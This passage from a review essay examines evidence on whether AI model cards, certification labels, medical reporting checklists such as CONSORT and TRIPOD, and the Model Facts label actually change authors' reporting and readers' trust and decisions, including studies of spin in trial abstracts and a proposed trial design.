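| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Students willing to deploy a model | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The ordinary screens already included the models' accuracy and error counts, and the additions did not improve any model. An extra chart could have justified a change of mind, such as by showing that the data covered the right kind of applicant. But the researchers did not test whether the models deserved the students' trust. If one had been unfit for use, 13 more students might have chosen to deploy it after seeing the same charts. The students also saw both versions, so some may have guessed which one the researchers expected them to prefer.

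Drozdal and colleagues also asked the students to rank 27 kinds of information by their importance for trust. Scores came first, and hyperparameters and the method of choosing them came last, although the tuning budget can determine which of two methods looks better. Knowing how the software created new variables came 25th, yet the diagram of that process raised trust about as much as the data charts did. People's stated needs therefore don't reliably predict what will sway them. This is a problem for methods such as IBM's, where the design of a document is based on what its future readers say they want to know.

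### Certificates and labels

With a certificate or label, readers don't have to judge the details themselves. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group received no information about the automated adviser's quality. Another learned that a reliable agency had certified its processes as unbiased. A third learned of a mathematical proof that the adviser took customers' preferences into account. A comparison group had a certified human adviser.

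The proof gave much stronger assurance than a test would. Testers can try an adviser on a thousand invented customers and still miss the one who gets a bad result. Formal verification covers every possible input. It can establish, for example, that no cautious customer will receive a high-risk portfolio, but not that the investment will make money.

These assurances had almost no effect on trust, although they did affect how well people felt they understood the adviser. With about 130 people per group, such an experiment would usually detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so a large effect on trust is unlikely but a small one is possible. Learning whether their investment had succeeded or failed then changed participants' trust substantially.

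The median investment was higher with the verified adviser (€65,000 compared with €50,000), but Tausch and colleagues present this only as a description of their sample. The abstract gives the sum available as €10,000, which is less than either median, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Earlier results are mixed. An experiment in 2024 found that AI certification labels had no effect on trust, while a 2016 study of security seals on shopping sites found that trust rose. One proposed explanation is that a label raises trust only when people start with little of it, and has no effect above a certain level. Stated preferences also differ from measured effects. About 71% of investors who had used an automated adviser called professional certification very important when choosing a financial adviser.

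A label's wording may influence readers' impressions without changing their decisions. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not significantly change judgments of three specific scenarios, but it did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent to participants, who had only read about it. A company could gain from that impression without improving its product.

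Errors may reduce a label's influence. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that users' trust was fragile when the labels were wrong. Those labels describe images rather than models, but a buyer who finds a false claim in one model card might also distrust the next.

### What a decisive trial would measure

None of these studies followed readers from opening a document to making a better decision:

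| Study | Noticing | Understanding | Trust | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Remarks about ethical problems | Reasoning aloud | – | Plans for an invented task |
| Crisan and colleagues | – | Description of the model | Opinions | – |
| Nunes and colleagues | Authors' remarks | – | – | – |
| Liang and colleagues | – | – | – | Downloads |
| Suresh and colleagues | Videos watched | – | Agreement with right and wrong advice | – |
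| Drozdal and colleagues | – | Self-rating | Amount only | Stated willingness to deploy |
| Tausch and colleagues | – | Self-rating | Amount only | Imaginary investment |
| Dorsch and Deroy | – | – | Amount only | – |

A decisive trial would measure all four on the same people, preferably engineers and buyers who choose models at work. Each would pick one of two door cameras, for example, for a building with a dark entrance. One camera has the higher overall score, but the other works better in poor light. The researchers would know the right answer from their own tests, and would randomly give each participant one of four documents:

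- the two overall scores and nothing else
- a sales brochure as long as a model card, without the results for poor light
- a standard model card for each camera
- the same cards with a one-sentence summary and a table of errors by lighting

The trial needs the brochure as a comparison. If it raised confidence as much as the cards did, readers would be responding to the amount of text rather than the facts in it. Some tasks should also use cards that lack the decisive figure, so that the best answer is to ask the developer or run a test. Otherwise the trial would reward people for trusting any card they are given.

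Software could record which sections participants opened, and a short quiz would test their understanding. To measure trust, the researchers could ask participants to estimate how often each camera would fail at the dark entrance, then compare the estimates with the true rates. Unlike *Misplaced Trust*, which offered no reward for correct answers, the study would give participants a bonus for choosing the right camera, to encourage careful reading.

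The trial would have to be much larger than most of those above. If half of the people with only the overall scores chose correctly, and a good card raised that share to 60%, the researchers would need about 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four groups would total about 1,540 people, compared with 23 in Boyd's experiment.

Measuring each step would also show where a document fails. If few people opened the section on lighting, the developer should move it or shorten the card. If they opened it but failed the quiz, the problem is the wording. If they passed the quiz and still chose the wrong camera, a clearer card would probably not help them.

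A laboratory task can't reproduce deadlines, prices or a manager's preferences. Hugging Face could test cards under real conditions by randomly choosing which of several hundred similar models get a new card now and which get one three months later. It would then need to ask a sample of people who downloaded each model what they were using it for, and compare their answers with the uses the card ruled out.

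## What medicine's reporting guidelines show about writing and reading

Medical journals have promoted reporting checklists since the 1990s, long enough for researchers to measure whether the checklists change what authors write. Researchers have also run randomised trials on how the wording of a report affects its readers. The experiments with model cards offer little evidence on either question.

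Mitchell and colleagues likened the model card to TRIPOD, a checklist for papers about models that predict whether a patient has a disease or how it will develop. Readers of a model card or such a paper need to know where the data came from, how often the model is wrong and for whom it is suitable.

| Checklist | First version | Papers it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT | 1996 | Randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance |
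| TRIPOD | 2015 | Studies that develop or test a prediction model |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Randomised trials of AI systems |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Studies of prediction models, including those that use machine learning |

### Trial reports in journals that endorse CONSORT

More than 600 journals endorse CONSORT, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* (2016). Endorsement can mean that authors must submit a completed checklist, or only that the journal's instructions recommend one.

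*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It used 27 measures of completeness: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about who knew which treatment a patient was getting, and a total score. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of the 27 measures, and significantly so on five, including the total score. At the 1% significance level used in the review, chance alone would produce only about 0.3 significant results in 27 tests.

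The ratios below compare the share of reports with an adequate description in endorsing and non-endorsing journals. The brackets contain 99% confidence intervals.

| Item | Ratio | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers hid the next patient's treatment from the staff enrolling patients | 1.81 (1.25–2.61) | 2,396 |
| How they chose the number of patients | 1.61 (1.13–2.29) | 1,843 |
| How they generated the random order | 1.59 (1.38–1.84) | 2,231 |
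| Background and reasons for the trial | 1.07 (1.01–1.14) | 513 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 (0.95–1.05) | 638 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 (0.56–1.62) | 683 |

If 30% of reports in non-endorsing journals explained how staff were kept from knowing the next treatment, a ratio of 1.81 would mean that about 54% did so in endorsing journals. This detail matters because a doctor who knows what the next patient will get can steer sicker patients away from a new drug. The large differences were all in technical details that an author could easily forget. Reporting of the treatments themselves, which hardly any author would leave out, did not differ.

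The fourth result is fragile. When Turner and colleagues excluded evaluations that did not fit their definition of endorsement, its interval widened to 0.87–1.27.

A more serious weakness is that nobody had randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, so endorsing journals may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors. Comparing the same journals before and after endorsement removes lasting differences between journals, but not the general improvement in reporting over time. Only 11 evaluations made that comparison, and fewer than five of them contributed data for 15 of the 27 measures. Three members of the review team also led the development of CONSORT.

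These weaknesses could make endorsement look more effective than it is. But Turner and colleagues could not find out whether editors checked that authors had followed the checklist, so their results may understate what a strictly enforced checklist could achieve. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors* (2018) reports that dozens of medical journals had begun to require a completed checklist with each manuscript. Requiring a checklist is stricter than recommending one, but an editor still has to compare it with the paper, because authors may answer as optimistically as they did at NeurIPS.

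### Adherence in studies of medical AI

CONSORT-AI adds items such as the version of the algorithm and how the researchers handled poor-quality input. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) examined 65 trials published after the guideline appeared. The median trial reported 90% of the recommended details, although only ten trials mentioned using the guideline and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Trial reports often left out details such as the algorithm's version and access to the system or its code.

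The results for generative AI are much worse. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, assessed 74 reports of medical trials, nearly all of them involving language models:

| What the authors should report | Reports that did so fully |
|---|---|
| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 98.6% |
| The system's output | 94.6% |
| Access to the system or its code | 41.9% |
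| Analysis of the system's errors | 36.5% |
| Version | 23.0% |
| How the researchers obtained and selected the input | 12.2% |
| How they handled poor-quality or missing input | 0% |

Part of the gap between the two reviews may come from scoring. Ko and colleagues counted an item only if the report answered every question under it. For the version item, a report had to give the version, whether it matched the one in earlier studies, and whether it changed during the trial. The 23% is the share of reports that gave all three, so more may have named a version. With partial credit, the score for obtaining and selecting input rises from 12.2% to 46.2%, but the score for poor-quality input reaches only 5.3%.

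The nine reports that stated they followed CONSORT-AI fully reported 64.0% of the applicable items, compared with 46.6% in the others. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference remained significant only for access to the system and people's role in handling the input. Authors who cite a guideline may be more careful anyway, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between journals. Ko and colleagues found no significant difference in reporting of the version between authors who cited the guideline and those who did not.

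Some gaps come from the CONSORT-AI checklist itself. Its items on input were designed for scans and similar data, for which researchers can set a minimum resolution. When a patient talks to a chatbot, the patient writes the input during the trial, so no protocol can fix its quality in advance. The checklist also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a language model's answers, and only 20 of the 74 reports gave it. A report could therefore satisfy every item and still lack something that other researchers need to repeat the trial. A model card for a 2026 chatbot can have similar gaps if developers use a template from 2018.

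Papers on prediction models have similar gaps. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) examined 53 studies of models that predict how ill a patient with COVID-19 will become. On average, studies using machine learning reported 28.4% of the applicable TRIPOD+AI items, and those using conventional statistics reported 38.1% of the TRIPOD items. None of the studies fully explained how the researchers had chosen the sample size.

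This comparison can't show whether TRIPOD+AI works, because all the studies date from 2020 to 2023, before it existed, and different checklists applied to the two groups. It does show that a checklist may achieve little if nobody asks for it. The original TRIPOD had been available since 2015, but only 16 of the 53 studies reported following it, seven supplied a completed checklist and four appeared in journals that suggested using it.

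*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) found higher adherence, averaging 60%, in 28 studies of AI and sexual health in cancer care. All 28 papers discussed their limitations, whereas most Hugging Face model cards had no section on them in 2022, probably because medical editors and reviewers expect a paragraph on limitations. The papers were much weaker on technical points. For example, only seven addressed class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than another in the training data.

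### Same data, different wording

A complete report can still mislead through its wording. Medical researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show. Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested its effect on 300 clinicians. They took abstracts that drew favourable conclusions from cancer trials with no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome, and rewrote each one without the spin. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, read an original abstract and half read a rewritten one, without knowing what the experiment was about.

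The clinicians answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average scores:

| Question | With spin | Without spin | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.030 |
| How rigorous was the trial? | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.034 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.029 |
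| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.18 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.061 |

The main result is the 0.71-point difference in the first row (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). That interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so spin moved the average rating by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect is small and could be close to zero. But these readers had written trial reports, run trials or reviewed grant applications, so they should have been hard to sway.

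The second row is more surprising. Clinicians who read the abstracts with spin rated the trial's methods lower but the treatment higher than those who read abstracts without spin. These are averages, so the sceptical readers may not have been the ones who were swayed, but greater scepticism across the group did not cancel out the effect of the wording.

Patients and the people who care for them reacted more strongly. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”*, gave them health news stories about drug studies, with or without spin, and asked about the benefit of the treatment. The results of Boutron's three trials were consistent:

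| Type of drug study in the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing in people | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0–2.3) |
| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0–2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4–3.2) |

These differences are 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations, roughly three times the effect on clinicians. The texts also differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that expertise protects readers. This isn't a fully independent replication either, because Boutron led both projects. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin and found only two that examined its effect on readers.

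The experiments show that wording alone can change a reader's judgment of the same study. They don't show that a template would prevent this, because the researchers removed the spin by rewriting the text. To test a template, they would have had to give some readers the same favourable claims under CONSORT headings. ASCO's article lists the forms that spin took in the trial abstracts, most of which have an equivalent in a model card:

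| Spin in a trial abstract | Equivalent in a model card | Would a required field expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The main outcome is not identified | The developer doesn't say which metric mattered most before testing | Yes, if the template asks |
| Safety data are missing | Known failures are missing | Yes |
| Only the favourable secondary outcomes appear | Only the best metrics appear | Only if the template names the metrics |
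| The text stresses a favourable subgroup | The text stresses the group with the fewest errors | Only if the template requires every group |
| The language or conclusion is too positive | "Robust performance" next to a mediocre score | No |

A fixed list of fields helps prevent omissions but does little to prevent spin, wording that makes results look better than they are. This fits reviews that still found spin in medical journals long after CONSORT appeared. Among 93 reports of heart trials without a significant main result, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019) found spin in 48% of the abstracts' conclusions. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2022) found it in about a third of abstracts in five leading journals. Spin might have been even more common without CONSORT.

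### The Model Facts label

Most clinicians will never read the paper behind a prediction tool, so a team at Duke University designed a one-page label for people who use the tool with patients. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) trace the idea to a model that estimated, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The team wanted doctors to use the model to start conversations about palliative care early, but someone then asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

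*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (2020) describes the fact sheet for the Duke model, which includes a warning against using the model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit their treatment. Such use could be dangerous. A 2015 model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used those predictions to ration intensive care would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive.

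The Model Facts label has these sections:

- name, version and the place where the hospital uses the model
- summary
- how the model calculates the risk
- validation and performance, including results for local patients
- uses and directions
- warnings
- other information, with links to publications

The example label, for a model that predicts sepsis, warns clinicians against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, using it in intensive care without further evaluation, or using it to assign treatment automatically. These instructions are more specific than most of the disclaimers on Hugging Face. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with the hospital's own results.

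Local results matter because a developer's figures may not hold elsewhere. Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, cite the well-known case of the Epic Sepsis Model. Its developer reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an independent test found 0.63, not far above guessing. Lohachab and colleagues' own clinical model card has separate fields for claimed and validated performance. They tried it on example cards but not with clinicians.

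Sendak and colleagues acknowledged that their label still needed rigorous testing. They pointed to the "Drug Facts" box, a summary of a medicine's benefits and harms that researchers had evaluated in several randomised trials. *Accelerating health system innovation* (2023) reports that Duke's innovation institute now makes Model Facts sheets for its own machine-learning projects, but use by the label's inventors doesn't show that it improves decisions.

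Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts to compare the Model Facts label with a model card and a completed TRIPOD+AI checklist, all describing the same model. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the model card least, but found none of the three sufficient. For example, Model Facts lacked the number of patients in the training data, while the checklist included it but was too technical in places. Clinicians also had trouble turning an AUC into a decision about a patient, as Sendak and colleagues had predicted.

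This is useful feedback for designers but weak evidence for ranking the formats. Everyone saw the three examples in the same order. One example used bullet points and another used continuous prose, so participants may have been judging the layout. The interviews recorded opinions, not whether anyone used the model more safely afterwards. Mingels and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which participants did not understand the label's table of performance and validation results.

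Clinicians may also see a clear label only after they have begun to rely on a model. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), clinicians tended to follow a model's estimates before they had any information about how it was trained and tested. The researchers had marked the model's predictions "Patient Level" and the results of a randomised trial "Population Level", and suspected that this wording made the predictions seem more relevant. They suggest that software could require clinicians to review the model's quality before seeing a prediction. Some clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues doubted that anyone would read yet another pop-up.

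### What carries over to machine learning

The evidence on reading applies best to AI documentation, because it concerns how people respond to favourable wording, and buyers of AI systems have no obvious protection against that. The size of the effect may differ, because the clinicians in Boutron's study had only an abstract, while an engineer can download a model and test it.

The evidence on writing carries over less well, since journals have power over authors that model platforms rarely use. Researchers need publications, and an editor can hold a paper back until they add missing details. On Hugging Face, developers can publish a model without any card. NeurIPS is more like a journal because it rejects papers without its checklist. A platform could refuse uploads with empty fields, but developers might respond by typing "N/A", as Google's teams did when they were unsure. Software can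 detect an empty field, but judging whether the text is relevant and fair requires something closer to an editor.

Trials also have a safeguard that most model evaluations lack. Researchers normally name the main outcome in a protocol before they see the results, so a reader can tell when an abstract reports a more flattering one instead. Without this safeguard, a developer can calculate ten metrics and then decide which to put first. To prevent this, developers would need to record their main metric, with a date, before running the tests. Copying CONSORT's headings into a model card would not be enough.

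Hospitals may be able to provide some of the missing enforcement. Sendak and colleagues propose that a committee approve each model and its label, much as existing committees oversee the use of medicines. Such a committee could refuse to install a sepsis model until the developer or the hospital had tested it on local patients. It would not depend on journals or on the model card requirements that the US government is about to drop.
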